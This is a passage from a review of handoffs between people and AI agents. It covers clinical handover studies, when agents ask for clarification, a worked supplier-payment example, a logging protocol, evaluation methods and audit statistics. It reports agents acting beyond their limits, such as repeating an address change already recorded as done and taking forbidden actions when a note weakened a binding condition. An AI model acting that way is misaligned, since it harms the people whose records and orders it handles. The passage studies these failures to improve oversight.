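The time savings are clearer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, studied three hospitals in Taiwan where nurses review and confirm AI-drafted notes. The average time per patient fell from between 3.45 and 4.32 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift, to between 1.17 and 2.54 minutes. These figures compare the months before and after the change and don't measure the quality of the notes.

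Nurses used to write their recommendations in a blank field on the form, but the model now drafts them from the patient's records, which could affect quality. The draft cannot include something a nurse noticed but never recorded, such as that a patient seemed more confused than the day before. The nurse can still add it, but a draft that looks complete is less of a reminder to do so than a blank field.

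Software could prompt discussion at a handoff and leave the nurse to explain what the record lacks. Nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* said that if AI flagged a high risk of a complication, they would discuss it and ask follow-up questions.

### What people leave out when they delegate

People leave out instructions that seem obvious and preferences they have not yet thought about. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often did not mention a brand until they saw the agent going against their preference. A longer form at the start might not have helped much.

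An agent with incomplete instructions can ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify agents' responses. Stating an assumption saves time, but it protects the user only if they read the assumption before the action takes effect.

Whether agents ask for clarification depends on what information is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested them on incomplete instructions for running computer systems. They tended to ask when they could see several possible targets, such as multiple failed workspaces, and did not know which one the user meant. When the purpose of the job was very vague, they tended to guess or to stop without asking. They did not ask more questions when the potential for damage was greater. The study's explanation is that knowing an action is dangerous does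 not show an agent which fact is missing.

How often an agent asks the user questions also depends on the software it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in another program, OpenCode. This may be because Codex has a specific tool for asking the user, though the study did not test that explanation. The explanation would fit the experiment on stuck coding agents, which gave up sooner once they had a tool for requesting help.

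Questions are less useful for discovering prohibitions than for clarifying goals. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but would do little to prevent agents from violating constraints. These estimates came from runs with complete instructions, not from real conversations. An agent can tell that it does not know which file to edit, but it has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of, so people should state prohibitions at the start.

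Excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore measures how well an agent judges when to ask, as well as how often it asks. Its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates could differ widely in judgement.

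*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests the agent's understanding directly. A coding agent questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further guidance. One score measures whether the software works, and another measures whether the agent can answer questions about what the client wanted. This resembles the test Zhu and colleagues propose for people, with the agent as the receiver.

### One job that changes hands three times

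Suppose a finance officer asks an agent to merge 240 pairs of duplicate supplier records before Friday's payments. The agent merges 212 pairs, then finds that one supplier, Harlow Print, has two different bank accounts. A person has to phone the supplier because the agent cannot.

| Transfer | What the sender has to write | Who must act next |
|---|---|---|
| Officer to agent | Merge the 240 pairs by Thursday evening. Do not choose between bank accounts until I have confirmed the right one by phone. If you find a conflict, stop and tell me. | The agent |
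| Agent to officer | Harlow Print has two bank accounts. I have merged 212 pairs and not started 27. I have not checked the merged records against Friday's payment list. Please ring the supplier on the number in its contract. I can resume once you have entered the confirmed account. | The officer, once she accepts |
| Officer to agent | I rang Harlow Print and entered the right account. This approval covers that supplier only. A colleague merged three of the 27 pairs while you were stopped. Merge Harlow Print and the other 24, then check every record against the payment list. | The agent |

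The officer remains accountable for the payments throughout, because an auditor cannot hold the agent accountable. Each handoff transfers only control of the records and the duty to act.

The riskiest period is probably the wait after the agent sends its message. If the officer is away on Wednesday afternoon, she does not know that the agent has stopped and that she needs to take over. The agent should therefore remain responsible for following up, by reminding her or contacting a named deputy, until someone accepts the work.

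The agent's message also omits what should happen to Harlow Print's payment if nobody answers the phone before Friday. A read-back would not reveal this omission, but the officer would notice it if she had to explain what Friday's payment run would do. A fallback in the original instructions, such as holding the payment, could have prevented the problem. Sun and colleagues' format for recording a blocking condition has a field for a fallback, but the four things a stuck agent's report needs do not include one.

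When the work returns to the agent, the agent's history is out of date. If it relies on that history, it may try to merge the three pairs that the colleague has already dealt with. The officer warns it about those in her note, but it should still reopen the records in case she has missed another change. She also has to state in the note that the approval covers only one supplier, or the agent might take it as permission to settle other suppliers' bank details too.

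### Protocols for people and agents

When people and AI agents share work, companies often leave the decisions in chat threads or people's memories. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording them. In the draft protocol, handoffs, approvals and requests for help become entries in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. An agent can also record that it has declined to make a decision, which would otherwise be hard to tell from a fault or a delay.

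When a person changes an agent's draft, CHAP can record the edit and the reason for it. It can also show whether the person kept the agent's decision and improved the wording, or replaced the decision. These details could help the next agent, which might otherwise receive only the final text with no explanation of the change. In the finance example, an auditor could use the log to see who approved Harlow Print's account and what the agent did next.

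CHAP is a specification, so it is not evidence that such records help people understand more or make fewer mistakes. Two versions of the software pass the project's own tests, which shows only that they can exchange the records correctly. Shahid and colleagues say that the protocol does not protect against a person who approves something without reading it. That approval could look the same in the log as a careful one.

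## Checking whether handoffs are working

Reviewers can judge a handoff process by comparing the note with the record, asking the receiver questions, measuring the work it takes to resume, or waiting for the final result. The later measures are closer to what people care about, but they depend more on things other than the handoff.

### Completeness of the note

To measure completeness, an assessor reads the record, lists what the receiver needs to know, and checks how much of it the handoff note contains. This method is easy to repeat and shows which items are missing.

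Scoring a handoff note against the record assumes that the record is accurate and complete. On Piper Alpha, neither log mentioned the safety valve, so a note that copied both logs perfectly would have scored 100 per cent. The score also depends on the assessor, since even clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better handoff, since a sender could get full marks by pasting in the whole chart. In Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs*, the emergency physician Robert Wears says a handoff should not be "a complete data dump", because irrelevant details obscure the important ones. It is safer to score a short list of essentials, such as open conditions and unfinished tasks, and to record the note's length.

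### What the receiver can answer

An assessor can also question the receiver, as researchers did with the interns in Chicago. The best questions require the receiver to use the information. At the waterworks, asking "Demand is rising, so can you switch on line B?" tests whether the operator knows why the sample at the laboratory matters, while "Is there a sample at the laboratory?" mostly tests memory.

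Good handoff notes do not guarantee good answers. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models either structured notes or an equally long extract from the end of the earlier agent's history. In coding tasks, the notes kept 93 per cent of the relevant file locations the earlier agent had seen, compared with 13 per cent for the extract. All six models found the relevant code more accurately with the notes, but they scored only 0.19 to 0.26, where 1 means exactly the right lines. Some of that code was in places the earlier agent may never have visited, so the shortfall cannot all be attributed to the notes.

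A model that answers questions about a handoff correctly may still act wrongly. In tasks with a simulated order system, models reported completed work correctly 87 per cent of the time with structured notes and 77 per cent with the extract, but they kept to the limit on repeating an update about 95 per cent of the time with both. In two of the 114 runs that Li and colleagues inspected, a model changed a delivery address again although its notes recorded the change as done. Both cases came from the same task, so the failure seems rare, but neither a completeness score nor a quiz would have caught it.

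An assessor's questions can also remind the receiver of something they were about to forget. To see how receivers normally behave, the assessor should observe some handoffs without asking anything.

### The effort needed to resume

For people, effort might mean the time before the first useful action or the number of calls back to the sender. For AI agents, it usually means steps and tokens. Measuring effort can reveal a poor handoff even when the task succeeds, because a capable receiver can often work out what is missing. In *Handoff Debt*, for example, notes saved every successor a lot of work but clearly raised the success rate of only one of the three models. A company that counted only finished tasks might have missed most of the notes' benefit.

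Low effort by the receiver can also be a bad sign. An agent told in a handoff note that security approval is a formality will send the vendor its summary immediately, while an agent with a better note will stop and ask. Evaluations therefore need to report the receiver's effort alongside the results and the time spent writing the note.

### The final outcome

The outcome matters most, but it is the weakest evidence of whether the handoff worked, because the receiver may have been lucky or unusually cautious. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* separately scores whether the note kept the condition binding and whether the executor took a forbidden action. This can reveal a note that weakened the condition even though the result was safe. A less careful executor might have caused harm by acting on the same note.

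*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends measuring outcomes by degree of progress because completion rates understate the loss at handoffs. A completion rate counts two failed agents the same even if one nearly finished.

An average score can overstate how well handoffs are working, though. With structured notes, GPT-5.4 met an average of 92.8 per cent of the requirements in Li's tasks, but it met all of them in only 52.1 per cent of tasks. This matters if a missed requirement was an open condition.

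Adding one requirement can change which kind of note looks better. All six models met every requirement on a larger share of tasks when they had structured notes. When Li and colleagues also required the agent to report the order's status correctly, five of the six models did worse with structured notes than with the extract, although four of those differences could be due to chance. Assessors should therefore choose the requirements before they see any results.

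### Measurement in hospitals

*Daily handover in surgery* (Ryan, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of attempts to improve handoffs between surgical doctors. Of these, 38 compared results before and after a change, so they share the main weakness of the nine-hospital I-PASS study. The 41 studies used 55 different outcomes: 27 about the handoff process, 14 about staff, 12 about patients and two about the hospital as a whole. The studies differed too much for their results to be combined.

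Many outcomes improved, but some of the improvements are weak evidence that handoffs got better. All 11 studies that found significantly better written handoffs had introduced a new document. A form with a box for allergies will usually lead more doctors to write down allergies, so the improvement partly reflects whether they filled in the form. Staff outcomes improved in 11 of 14 cases, but these results came mainly from questionnaires, none of them validated.

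Seven of the 12 patient outcomes improved significantly in at least some studies. These apparently include adverse events, although only one of the seven studies that measured them found an improvement. Only one of the 41 studies calculated in advance how large a sample it needed.

*Physician inpatient handoffs*, by Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, found a similar pattern across hospital medicine. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them. In the Argentine trial of I-PASS, staff followed the format much more closely, but preventable adverse events did not fall.

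One remedy is a core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a field agrees to measure and report. *Surgical Handover Core Outcome Measures (SH-CORE)* (Ryan, Devane and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for one. About 40 people from each of three groups (surgical staff, patients and their families, and researchers) would rate possible outcomes from 1 to 9. An outcome would go to a final meeting if at least 70 per cent of each group rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15 per cent rated it 3 or lower. It would then need 80 per cent of the votes to be included.

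*Patient perceptions of outcomes used to evaluate in-hospital handover interventions* (Ryan, Biesty and colleagues, 2025) added patients' views, which the surgical studies had mostly neglected. In March 2025, *Enhancing the quality of surgical care through improved patient handover processes* (Ryan and McNamara) still described a core set of outcomes as "urgently needed". A common list would make studies easier to combine but would not make before-and-after comparisons more reliable.

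Agreeing on a list is hard partly because people disagree about what handoffs are for. Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, found seven functions for handoffs and argued that each calls for different improvements. Completeness is a natural measure for a handoff meant to transfer information. To check whether a handoff transferred responsibility, an assessor could ask both parties separately who will do each task and compare their answers.

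Handoffs can also catch mistakes, so an assessor might count the errors that receivers find. Wears told Relias Media that his team set out to find weaknesses in handoffs but soon saw some that rescued a case before it went wrong. A hospital that measured only completeness could fail to notice the harm from adopting a format that discouraged doctors from questioning each other.

Patterson and Wears think a handoff serves several purposes at once, so no single score will be enough. *Shift-to-Shift Handoff Research* concluded that the literature did not support recommending any particular standardised tool.

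### Resuming the same work twice

A tester can compare handoffs between AI agents by saving the work at a checkpoint, copying it, and giving each copy to a different successor, for example one with a note and one without. A hospital cannot hand over the same patient twice, so the closest it can get is a simulation, like the one in Geneva.

One successor gets the note, another gets no account of the earlier work, and a third gets the full record. Comparing the first two shows what the note contributes, and comparing the first and third shows what it loses. Based largely on the method in *Handoff Debt*, a fair test would go as follows:

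1. Decide in advance when to interrupt the work, using events that are visible in the log, such as the first failed test. Include every such point, not just the interesting ones.
2. Save everything the agent can change, including files, databases and permissions. Replace outside services with simulated ones if their state cannot be saved.
3. Write the note before any successor starts, using only what was known at the checkpoint.
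4. Give every successor the same model, task, tools and limits. Change only what it receives from the earlier agent.
5. Repeat each run, because a model can behave differently from the same starting point.
6. Compare the runs from each checkpoint with one another, looking at what the successor knew and did as well as its effort and result.

Comparing runs in pairs removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. When Qwen took over with free notes, 158 of 181 takeovers had the same result as without them. Sixteen of the other 23 succeeded only with the notes, and seven only without them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the evidence that the notes helped is suggestive but not conclusive.

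The full record is an imperfect standard, because a successor may fail to find what it needs there. Li and colleagues therefore added a version in which they told GPT-5.4 the correct state of the work:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Extract from the end of the history | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
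| Structured notes | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Correct state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

In the last column, the model scored about six percentage points higher with the full history than with the structured notes, and another 27 points higher with the correct state. Its main difficulty was therefore working out the current state, even with the full history. Better notes could help by giving that state directly, provided the writer had worked it out.

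Li and colleagues had to cut some of the prose summaries short to make the first three versions equally long, so that none benefited from extra space. Structured notes still led, but by less, in a comparison that excluded the shortened summaries and the tasks where structured notes had extra guidance.

The tester also needs a run in which the original agent carries on, because none of these versions shows whether it was wise to hand over at all. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends this run as the reference condition.

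### An audit of 40 handoffs

Most organisations have to judge the handoffs they already have. Suppose a hospital picks 40 at random from the past month, and a reviewer finds that six of the notes omit an open condition. The rate is 15 per cent, but another 40 handoffs would probably give a different figure. For a share p in a sample of n, Wilson's method gives a 95 per cent interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

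where z is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 7 to 29 per cent.

The audit suggests that the hospital is probably missing a target of 5 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, only about one audit in 70 would find six or more omissions. The hospital also has six cases to investigate. But the audit is too small to tell whether the problem affects one handoff in 14 or more than one in four, and far too small to rank wards. It also doesn't show whether the receivers learned of the conditions in conversation, or whether any patients came to harm.

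The interval accounts only for chance, not for conditions that the reviewer overlooked or that nobody had recorded. It would also be too narrow if one careless doctor had written ten of the notes.

The 15 per cent figure may understate the problem, because it may include handoffs that had no open condition to omit. If only 20 of the 40 handoffs had one, the omission rate among those 20 is 30 per cent, with an interval of about 15 to 52 per cent.

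Now suppose the hospital introduces a new form, and a second audit of 40 finds three omissions. The rate has halved, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance nearly half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each audit needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 15 to 7.5 per cent requires auditing 275 handoffs before the change and 275 after. The first audit leaves the starting rate uncertain, so the number of handoffs needed is uncertain too. To detect a halving, each audit would need about 125 handoffs if the starting rate were 29 per cent and about 630 if it were 7 per cent.

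The hospital could save work by auditing only handoffs with an open condition. If the rate among those handoffs is 30 per cent, a sample of 118 in each audit would be enough to detect a fall to 15 per cent. Auditors would have to search more records to find these handoffs, but would check fewer notes in detail.

### Testing communication between agents

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a system of AI agents as a whole, because agents that pass their own tests can still fail when they work together.

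Reid and colleagues favour handoffs with fixed fields, which software can check and testers can attach logs to. In one example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without saying where the traveller is. The booking agent assumes the trip starts at head office and books a flight from the wrong airport. A blank field for the departure airport would have made it stop and ask. Reid and colleagues also want systems to log what the receiver inferred from a message, so that an investigator can find where a false assumption began.

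Fixed fields do not guarantee that both sides read them the same way. In another example, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier reads the same entries as 18 crates for 3 July. The order would pass a format check because every field is complete. The report therefore recommends an agreed vocabulary and joint tests for agents from different organisations.

It also recommends deliberately introducing faults at handoffs, such as corrupted results, late replies or a missing agent, and measuring whether the system contains the faults, recovers from them or makes them worse. For example, a tester could delete an open condition from a note and see whether any later agent stops. Because the tester knows how many faults were introduced, they can calculate the share that the system catches, which an auditor of real handoffs cannot do for conditions that nobody recorded.

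Reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest giving them a sample of finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The scores would include accuracy, time taken and the number of handoffs missed. Reviewers who cannot follow a finished job at their own pace are unlikely to catch a bad handoff while the agents are still working.

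The report offers these recommendations as guidance and does not test them together. According to the report, existing tests use simplified simulations, so what testers see differs widely from what happens in real use. Testers also have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results, and the resources needed can become prohibitive as the number of agents grows. For a small team, the best way to start is probably to plant a few faults at the handoffs where a mistake would be hardest to undo.
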